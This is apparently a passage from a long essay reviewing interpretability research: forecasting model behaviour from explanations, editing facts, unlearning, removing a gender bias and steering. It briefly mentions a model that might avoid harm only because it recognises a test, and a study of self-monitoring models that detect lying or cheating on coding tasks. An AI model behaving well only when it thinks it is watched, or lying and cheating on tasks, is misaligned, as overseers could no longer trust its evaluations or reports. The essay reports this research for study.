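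A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. A capable model usually answers "Can penguins fly?" correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanation and just answered the question would often match the model. The fair comparison is with a forecaster who has all the same information except the explanation:

uplift = score with the explanation − score without it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much explanations improved predictions on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini was given the passage and a smaller model's answer to one question, then predicted that model's answer to the other. Adding the word that had mattered most for the first answer changed the share of predictions that exactly matched the smaller model's answer by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, depending on the smaller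 model. Adding the most important sentence raised the share by 10 to 17 points, and adding the smaller model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24.

However, much of the gain from the reasoning remained when GPT-5-mini was predicting a different model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. An explanation can therefore improve forecasts by helping the forecaster with the task itself, without revealing much about the model.

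Anyone who can write an input and recognise the behaviour they are looking for can run the model to see what it will do. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that judging a system's safety requires predictions about situations that nobody has tested, and some of those are hard to test. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers describes a model that refrains from seriously harming someone in a test. To find out whether it refrained only because it recognised the test, an experimenter would need a convincing scenario in which the model could, say, kill a person. It is also hard to test for flaws in an answer that are too subtle for people to notice.

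Forecasts would also be hard to check in those cases. Researchers therefore test explanations where they can run the model and see whether the forecast was right, before using them where they can't.

### The CHIVE study

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a test of this kind on behaviour that nobody had planted in the models. Their pipeline, developed in a research programme at Anthropic, is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

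1. **Sampling.** The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. **Prompt edits.** Opus tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model counts the answers that show the behaviour.
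4. **Verification.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues keep investigations with an average score of at least 8 over five judgements.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names apparently caused it.

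Each investigation supplies claims to forecast, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because Opus had thought those edits worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims that had vague causes, involved edits that changed several things at once, or had results that didn't repeat, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

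The forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original prompt and answer and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. A sparse autoencoder returned the labels of the 15 most active features at each chosen token. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, replied to Opus's questions. A natural-language autoencoder returned a free-form description of the activation at each chosen token.

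The table shows the results for Opus and two other forecasters. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the forecaster rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the forecaster had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
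| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

None of the tools helped any of the forecasters, and two tools made Gemini's forecasts clearly worse. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and tokens, but at every setting Opus's score with a tool was between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its transcript-only score, which is within chance variation. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

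### Why the tools did not help

The forecasters took the tools' output into account. In one of the earlier runs, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, the forecaster gave a 50% chance that this would change the recommendation. It lowered the chance to 25% because the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about whether MiniLM can generate text. This made the forecast more accurate, since Gemma kept recommending models of the same kind.

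In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The forecaster lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%, but changing it stopped Gemma from looking up the channel.

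Over the whole test, such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The natural-language autoencoder mostly moved forecasts towards "no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference, and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools helped little because they named the relevant features but not the causal relations between them. The descriptions usually mentioned the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but both were already visible in the transcript. Among the descriptions the forecaster requested, a statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour appeared for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but adding them to the transcript-based forecasts raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

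This may also explain why the same kinds of tools worked in earlier tests. Those tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word. The word could stand out because it showed up in the activations but not in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause was usually one of many prompt details that the tools described.

The result doesn't show that mechanistic explanations in general are useless for forecasting, because all three tools describe activations and none traces how one component affects another, as a circuit does. Karvonen and colleagues think activations may be inherently insufficient for causal claims, in which case forecasters would need access to weights or circuits. Better tools might also extract more information from the activations.

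The test excluded steering and activation patching because a forecaster who can intervene on the model comes close to running the experiment. It also favoured forecasters who read transcripts, because changing the prompt could reveal the cause of every behaviour. Most of the behaviours were simple, and nobody knows how high a perfect forecaster could score. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues say the tools may still be valuable for questions about a model's internal state, including those in Anthropic's safety reports, but that causal claims based on them are only "suggestive evidence". That seems right. A tool that fails this test could still work on harder cases, but we now have less reason to expect that.

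### Training a model to forecast itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on such claims about the models' own behaviour. The trained models came within 0.03 of the AUROC that Opus 4.8 achieved from transcripts. A different model trained on the same claims did just as well, so this result did not depend on any special self-knowledge.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reached a different conclusion about detecting misbehaviour such as lying or cheating on coding tasks. It describes training Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate "observer" role and answer questions about its own conduct. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models given the observer's training data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence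 that sharing weights with the monitored model helps.

It probably isn't the whole reason, since those two models also did much worse than the outside model, which had no such training. When the observer reasoned before answering, it only roughly matched the outside model. Even if access to the weights does help the observer forecast, its answers don't show which components produced the behaviour, so they don't give people an explanation they could use to make forecasts themselves.

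### Changing a classification with an igloo

Some explanations of neurons have led to correct predictions about a model's output. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes in photographs. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they searched for the combination of simple labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched the parts of images that activated it. One neuron's description was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Because these neurons connect directly to the outputs, the connection weights show which scenes each neuron makes the network more or less likely to predict.

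The "not blue" neuron contributed heavily to the answer "swimming hole". Mu and Andreas reasoned that making the water blue should weaken that answer, and when they did, the network answered "grotto" instead. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

Mu and Andreas did the same with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A neuron that responded to "nobody" in the second sentence made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". The model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, the model called it a contradiction.

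These are the kind of predictions Casper asked for, about specific inputs that fool the model. But there are only a few examples, built by hand, and the paper doesn't report how many edits failed. In a test of different sizes and positions, the igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, while an edit meant to turn a street into a fire escape was less reliable.

Someone might also have found some of the edits without looking at neurons. Blue water had the same effect on several other networks trained on the same photographs, so the cause was probably a bias in the photographs. Earlier researchers had found, by counting words, that "nobody" was strongly associated with contradictions in the sentence model's training data. The igloo is better evidence that the neuron's description was useful, because it didn't have the same effect on the other networks, so a person with only the training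 photographs would have had less reason to try it.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

An explanation might also help by showing when a model's answer is unreliable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They chose tasks whose mechanisms researchers already understood at least partly, then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rewording them or adding typos.

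In their account of the IOI task, the model carries a signal for whether the answer is the first or the second name. They located this signal with distributed alignment search, the training procedure that Makelov and colleagues had used. To judge whether the model's answer to a new prompt was right, they copied the signal from that prompt into several others that the model was known to answer correctly. If the signal means "first", a prompt that begins with Tom and Anna should now produce "Tom". If the copied signal reliably has the predicted effect, the model probably computed it properly on the new prompt, and its answer there is probably right.

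Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from activations at the end of the prompt. They changed the prompts in two ways for each of five tasks. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method, for one change per task.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Copied signal |
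|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Whether a price is in a range, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The copied signal was the best predictor for eight of the ten changes, and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. Its advantage depended on how well researchers understood the task. On the unchanged exam questions, where they knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, confidence was a slightly better predictor (0.81 against 0.79).

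Just knowing which activations carry the signal helped with prediction. On IOI with names from another language, a probe scored 0.81 when Huang and colleagues trained it on those activations, compared with 0.61 for the usual probe. But some signals in early layers strongly controlled the answer and were still poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computes them equally well when its answer is wrong.

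This is good evidence that a causal account can be practical, since it beat reasonable alternatives on inputs not used to find it. But this is narrower than forecasting, because the method has to run the model on the new prompt first and then predicts only whether the answer is right, not what it will be. Huang and colleagues also chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Anyone who can read an IOI sentence can check the answer directly. The method would be most valuable on tasks where people can't do that, but they usually know less about the mechanism in those tasks.

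In the closest later test, De Varda and colleagues' arithmetic circuit predicted Llama's errors no better than the model's own uncertainty did. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' result, because the task was different and the circuit was used in a simpler way, but it suggests that the advantage they found over confidence may not be general.

### Forecasts from parts that do not cause the behaviour

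Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can be reliable guides to its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a counterexample in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for a string such as "())(", which has as many opening as closing parentheses but is not properly nested.

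Li and colleagues used only strings like those in training to look for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Knowing whether a model had these heads improved the forecasts even after the researchers accounted for training settings such as the number of layers.

But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule. An engineer who assumed these heads carried out the rule would have made a good forecast for the wrong reason, and would have wrongly predicted the effect of removing them. The heads seem to be a trace of how a model learned the task, much as a genetic marker can predict a trait without causing it.

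Such traces can also miss things. Some one-layer models judged the new strings entirely by their first symbol, although they didn't do this on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this habit was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Their forecasts also rest on a pattern across many similar models, and a developer with one large model can't easily check whether that pattern holds for it.

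### Were the successes selected?

In all of these successes, researchers had evidence connecting something inside the model to its output. Mu and Andreas had the weights between the neurons and the answers, Huang and colleagues had interventions, and Li and colleagues had a correlation across hundreds of models. Wang and colleagues had such evidence for the IOI circuit, which led them to expect errors when both names are repeated, and Gao and colleagues had it for the bracket-counting circuit, which led them to expect errors on long lists. The tools in CHIVE mostly didn't provide this evidence. They described what was active in the model, but the forecaster had to guess how it affected the output.

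The successes also came from favourable cases. Mu and Andreas picked their examples, Huang and colleagues picked tasks with known mechanisms, and Li and colleagues designed a task with two obvious rules. This doesn't make the predictions less correct, but we can't use them to estimate how often an explanation of a new behaviour would help. CHIVE is better for this because its behaviours weren't chosen to suit the tools. It did select behaviours with clear causes, but the tools still gave no uplift when Karvonen and colleagues put back the claims they had filtered out.

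Successes reported without a comparison can also look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers find the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour, and the models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The descriptions may have contained hints, because their writers knew the causes. Even so, the four cases don't show that the autoencoder found causes a good guesser would have missed.

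A competition can reduce this kind of selection by setting the problems in advance. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved, along with access to the model's internals, and must predict whether the model will fail on most versions of the problem with changed details. The 30 test problems stay private, so entrants can't choose the ones that suit their methods. In the organisers' trials on one model, a probe was right up to 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method uses an explanation of how the model solves the problem, so an entry that does would have to beat 69% to show that the explanation improves the predictions.

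## Does knowing where a behaviour is computed help to change it?

Control is the second use that Casper named. Researchers may know which part of a model holds a fact or produces a habit, but the best place to edit the model to change its behaviour may be elsewhere. In an invented example, a prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is. Layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model each add 1 to the score for "Paris", and nothing adds to the score for "Rome". Those three layers hold the fact, but deleting layer 6's contribution still leaves "Paris" ahead by 2. Layer 20 contributes nothing to the original answer, yet an edit that makes it add 5 to "Rome" changes the answer.

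An edit in the right place can also fail because later components compensate for it (self-repair). An edit that works can still damage other behaviour. If layer 6 also helps the model recall where the Louvre is, the edit may change that answer too.

A test of control therefore has to measure more than whether the output changed. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, ask whether an intervention works outside the setting where researchers found it, whether it leaves unrelated abilities intact, and whether it beats ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". If researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should do so when the question is reworded and still place the Louvre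 in Paris. The edit should also have some advantage over stating in the prompt that the tower is in Rome.

If the claim is that the location matters, the test needs one more comparison, which is the same edit somewhere else.

### Editing facts in GPT-J

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made that comparison for 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noised prompt again, but copy in the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token, and measure how much of the probability comes back:

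tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noised)) / (p(original) − p(noised))

If the copied activations brought the probability back to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51. A large effect suggests that the layers whose activations were copied carry the fact. Hase and colleagues copied activations from five layers at a time and scored the middle layer by the largest effect at any token.

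To change the facts, they mainly used an editing method called ROME. It treats an MLP layer as a memory in which a pattern that stands for the subject retrieves information about it. ROME alters one of the layer's weight matrices so that the same pattern retrieves something else. By default it edits layer 6 of GPT-J, because causal tracing had pointed to the early and middle layers when averaged over many facts. The measure of success was the rewrite score:

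rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

Here *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97. Separate scores measured whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left similar facts unchanged, such as the location of Marseille after an edit about Paris.

ROME and a related method, MEMIT, can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9, even though tracing placed many of those facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing layer 6 worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), whereas it should have worked better on them if location mattered. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

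Those figures alone would be weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals: erasing the fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it had given to the noised prompt, and making it give the right answer despite the noise. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in edit success. That left much for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when fine-tuning made the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which is nearly the same situation as tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer would have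 worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Their explanation is that causal tracing finds where a fact travels when the model recalls it, while an editor needs to know where a change will override it. They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", but leave this as a hypothesis. It is slightly puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, so one might expect a fact to have to enter at the right point.

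Tracing gave a useful hint about which position in the sentence to edit, but not about which layer to edit for a particular fact. It had drawn attention to the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example), and ROME does work better on average when it edits the representation there. The researchers don't conclude that the tracing results were false or worthless. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and two models of modest size.

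### Truthfulness in randomly chosen heads

If an edit can work where a fact isn't stored, a successful edit is only weak evidence of where the fact is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a successful edit that most readers would wrongly take as good evidence that truthfulness is localised in particular attention heads. The edit uses an existing method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding a vector to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method picks the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. With the method's own vectors, editing these heads worked much better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

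Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the chosen heads, the trained edit made answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning across all the heads did, but it often did just as well at the random heads. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and 5 of them were each enough alone. None of those 5 distinguished true answers well.

The choice of heads did help the simpler method, which computes its vector from the same activations that it uses to pick the heads. Someone who can't train an edit might therefore still want to know which heads to use. But when the edit is trained, its location hardly matters, at least for this model and this set of questions. Makelov and colleagues' successful patch through a layer with random weights supports the same conclusion.

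### Making a model forget

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous instructions, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Many first try to locate the weights that store the knowledge, then change only those weights. When such a method fails, it's hard to tell whether it changed the wrong weights or whether the choice of weights doesn't matter.

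Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these possibilities by choosing where the knowledge would be stored. They trained Llama and OLMo models on facts about fictitious authors, then taught each model a further set of facts while updating only a random 10% of its value vectors (the rows of an MLP's second weight matrix). Next, they tried to remove those added facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%. Targeting the true location never made a significant difference across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention (every p-value was above 0.3). With one common method on Llama, the balance score (higher is better) was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one.

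They also tried a more direct method, training each MLP layer to produce the outputs it had produced before the model learned the facts. The random region could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true one. This supports Hase and colleagues with a cleaner design, because a faulty search for the facts can't explain the result. However, knowledge deliberately confined to 10% of the value vectors may behave differently from knowledge learned in ordinary training.

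Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, think the problem is the kind of localisation used. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, because editing the parts it selected often did no better than updating the whole model. In their view, methods that rank parts by their effect on the output tend to select the parts that turn a recalled fact into an answer. Changing those parts can block one route to the fact but leave the fact itself in the model. They therefore tried to find the MLP layers that look up the fact.

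One of Guo and colleagues' tasks was to change which sport a model associates with certain athletes. They trained simple classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and edited the "lookup" layers, where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They then tested the edited facts with multiple-choice questions, a format not used to train the edits. Averaged over three models, edits at the lookup layers produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than edits elsewhere. They also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup layers.

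The advantage didn't hold for every task. Most choices of location did about equally well when the task was to change every athlete in one sport to golf. The relearning result also comes from a single task, because in the others the facts came back too easily or not at all, whatever the location. Still, the comparison included random MLP layers, so editing MLPs in general can't explain the result. The relearning result also explains how a location could matter without affecting what Lee and colleagues measured, since their experiment tested what models had forgotten and retained but not whether the facts returned after more training.

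In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) put personal details of invented people into known weights of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested three leading unlearning methods. They measured whether each method changed the right weights by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set had changed more, or more meaningfully, than one from outside it. A method that ignores location scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A simple method that Boglioni and colleagues gave the correct location scored 0.915, but SimNPO suppressed the addresses in the model's outputs almost as well.

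Then they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address 200 times. The method that used the true location leaked the fewest addresses, and the two methods that try to locate the knowledge leaked many. This suggests that knowing the correct location helps to erase information rather than merely hide it. But the methods also differ in how they unlearn, so location may not explain the whole difference. The advantage over SimNPO also disappeared for phone numbers and driver's licences.

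*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses activation patching on 128 pairs of contrasting prompts to select 1% of a model's weights, and changes only those. The edited models were harder to retrain to recover the lost capability, though the paper tested only one fine-tuning procedure. The method is about 34 times faster than full retraining, which takes 18.5 hours, but most unlearning methods are faster than full retraining, whether or not they use information about where a capability is computed.

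The side effects of unlearning depend on how a model represents knowledge, as well as on which weights are changed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies only the model, keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms tested, models lose less of what they should keep when their representations of the unwanted and wanted knowledge overlap less. If two kinds of knowledge share the same structure, an engineer who knows exactly where each is computed may still be unable to remove one without harming the other.

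### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In the strongest example of explanations guiding control, the researchers needed to know what the parts represented as well as where they were. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads or neurons. They estimated how much each feature affected an output and kept the ones with the largest effects, leaving only a few dozen for a person to inspect.

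They used this to correct a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. Its task was to identify whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could classify every example correctly from gender alone.

The correction, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67 in a classifier based on the small language model Pythia-70M and 46 in one based on Gemma-2-2B.
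2. Read examples of text that activates each feature, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the person's profession. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the final layer of the classifier on the same biased data, with those features still off.

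Marks and colleagues tested the resulting classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "profession" is the percentage of people whose profession the classifier got right. "Gender" is the percentage whose gender matched its answer, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". The ideal is about 50%, because the four groups are the same size. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups, also as a percentage.

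| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
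| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT didn't have the labels in that data. Turning off the same number of random features had no effect, so the gain came from choosing the right ones. On Pythia, turning off features chosen by people worked better for the worst-performing group than turning off features chosen automatically using the balanced data. The same automatic procedure worked badly with neurons, because the neurons that carried the most information about gender were also useful for recognising professions.

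On Gemma, turning off the features stopped the classifier from relying on gender, but it also removed information about professions, and accuracy for the worst group was only 50%. The concept bottleneck, a rival method in which the classifier is given only how closely a biography matches each concept on a list, did much better at that stage. SHIFT overtook it only after retraining, which repaired the damage without bringing the bias back.

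This is a success in Casper's sense, and it extended to kinds of people missing from the training data. The labels were good enough for this task, although labels based on activating examples can be unreliable. However, Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves after building the dataset around gender, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who didn't suspect gender would have made the same choices. Both models are also small, and the main comparison leaves out what an engineer who suspected gender might try first, deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies.

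### Steering against prompting

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. An engineer who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can raise the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", or simply prompt the model to do so. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model.

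Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the answer included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer rated 0 on any question scores 0 overall. The score therefore penalises side effects, since steering too hard can produce text that mentions the bridge in every line and makes no sense. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of each intervention using one set of instructions and scored it on another.

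Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoder features were not competitive, and did worse than a method called difference-in-means. It takes the average activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds the difference to the model's activations. Calculating this difference requires no theory of how the model works. The supervised methods had an advantage, because they could learn from up to 144 examples per concept, while the autoencoders had learned their features without labels. But the 500 concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

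If many of those labels were wrong, the benchmark may have tested the labels more than the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) examined this using posts that users of the website Stack Exchange had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by how well each feature's activity predicted the tag, and discarded features that seemed to have little influence on the output. Steering with the remaining features worked almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but not as well as prompting.

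So carefully chosen features can steer much better than the first comparison suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each run and set the steering strength separately for each feature, which AxBench did not do, so their result applies to good features rather than typical ones. They also used labelled data, which an engineer could use to calculate a difference-in-means vector instead.

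Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting may be an unfair baseline for steering, because developers train these models to follow instructions. For most users, that training makes prompting the right comparison. Steering could still be useful where prompts are weak, for instance when a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions. AxBench doesn't test such cases, because it scores whether a concept appears in an ordinary answer.

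### When the explanation does the work

One way to test what an explanation contributes to an intervention is to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen parts of the model. When Wang and Veitch edited random heads instead of the ones that seemed to encode truthfulness, the trained edit often worked as well, so the explanation had contributed little. When Marks and colleagues removed random features instead of the ones they had judged irrelevant, the classifier still sorted people by gender, which suggests that their explanation did contribute.

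The difference depends on whether the training examples were enough to identify the intended change. The truthfulness data contained true and false answers to the same questions, so an edit almost anywhere in the model could be trained to make the right change. The same is true of making a model mention a bridge in its answers. In such cases an engineer can prompt, fine-tune or add a vector, then check the result on new inputs and look for side effects, without knowing how the model works. But every biography fitted both a rule based on profession (professor or nurse) and one based on gender (man or woman), so more training on the biographies could not have favoured the right rule. Someone had to look at what the features responded to and decide which ones should count.

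Something similar may hold when the outputs can't show whether an edit has removed a fact or only stopped the model from stating it. Both kinds of edit can produce the same answers until someone rewords the question or retrains the model. Guo and colleagues had reason to expect edits to the lookup layers to hold up better under rewording and retraining, because they had an account of what those layers do. Causal tracing had shown only that certain layers affect the answer, which was not enough to choose where to edit.

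## What is a partial explanation good for?

How complete an explanation must be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Marks and colleagues, for example, removed a gender bias from a classifier without knowing how most of the classifier worked.

### What one verified case can support

One well-tested case can show that a mechanism exists. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a project on why language models make things up, in which researchers found sparse autoencoder features that seemed to indicate whether the model had learned any facts about a name in the text. Steering with these features made the model invent answers instead of answering "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. This is good evidence that the model has an internal signal for recognising names, even though the researchers noticed the features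 by chance and picked them because they looked interesting.

A partial finding can also suggest an experiment. In another project that Google DeepMind describes, researchers compared a reasoning model, trained to work through problems in writing, with the base model it was made from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model was decent at this backtracking once "Wait" had been written. The researchers guessed that training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack, so they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

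The third use is tracing a single failure. Zhang and colleagues found the attention heads that lead GPT-2 small to answer "Courtney" in a sentence where Courtney gives a bone to Sara. Their account explains that error even if other errors have other causes.

None of these cases can show that a model never does something, or that no other part of it does the same job. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, gives the example of a neuron that fires on French text. The neuron shows that the model can detect French, but there may be several such neurons, and some may matter far more than others. Compact proofs cover every possible input, but so far only for very small networks.

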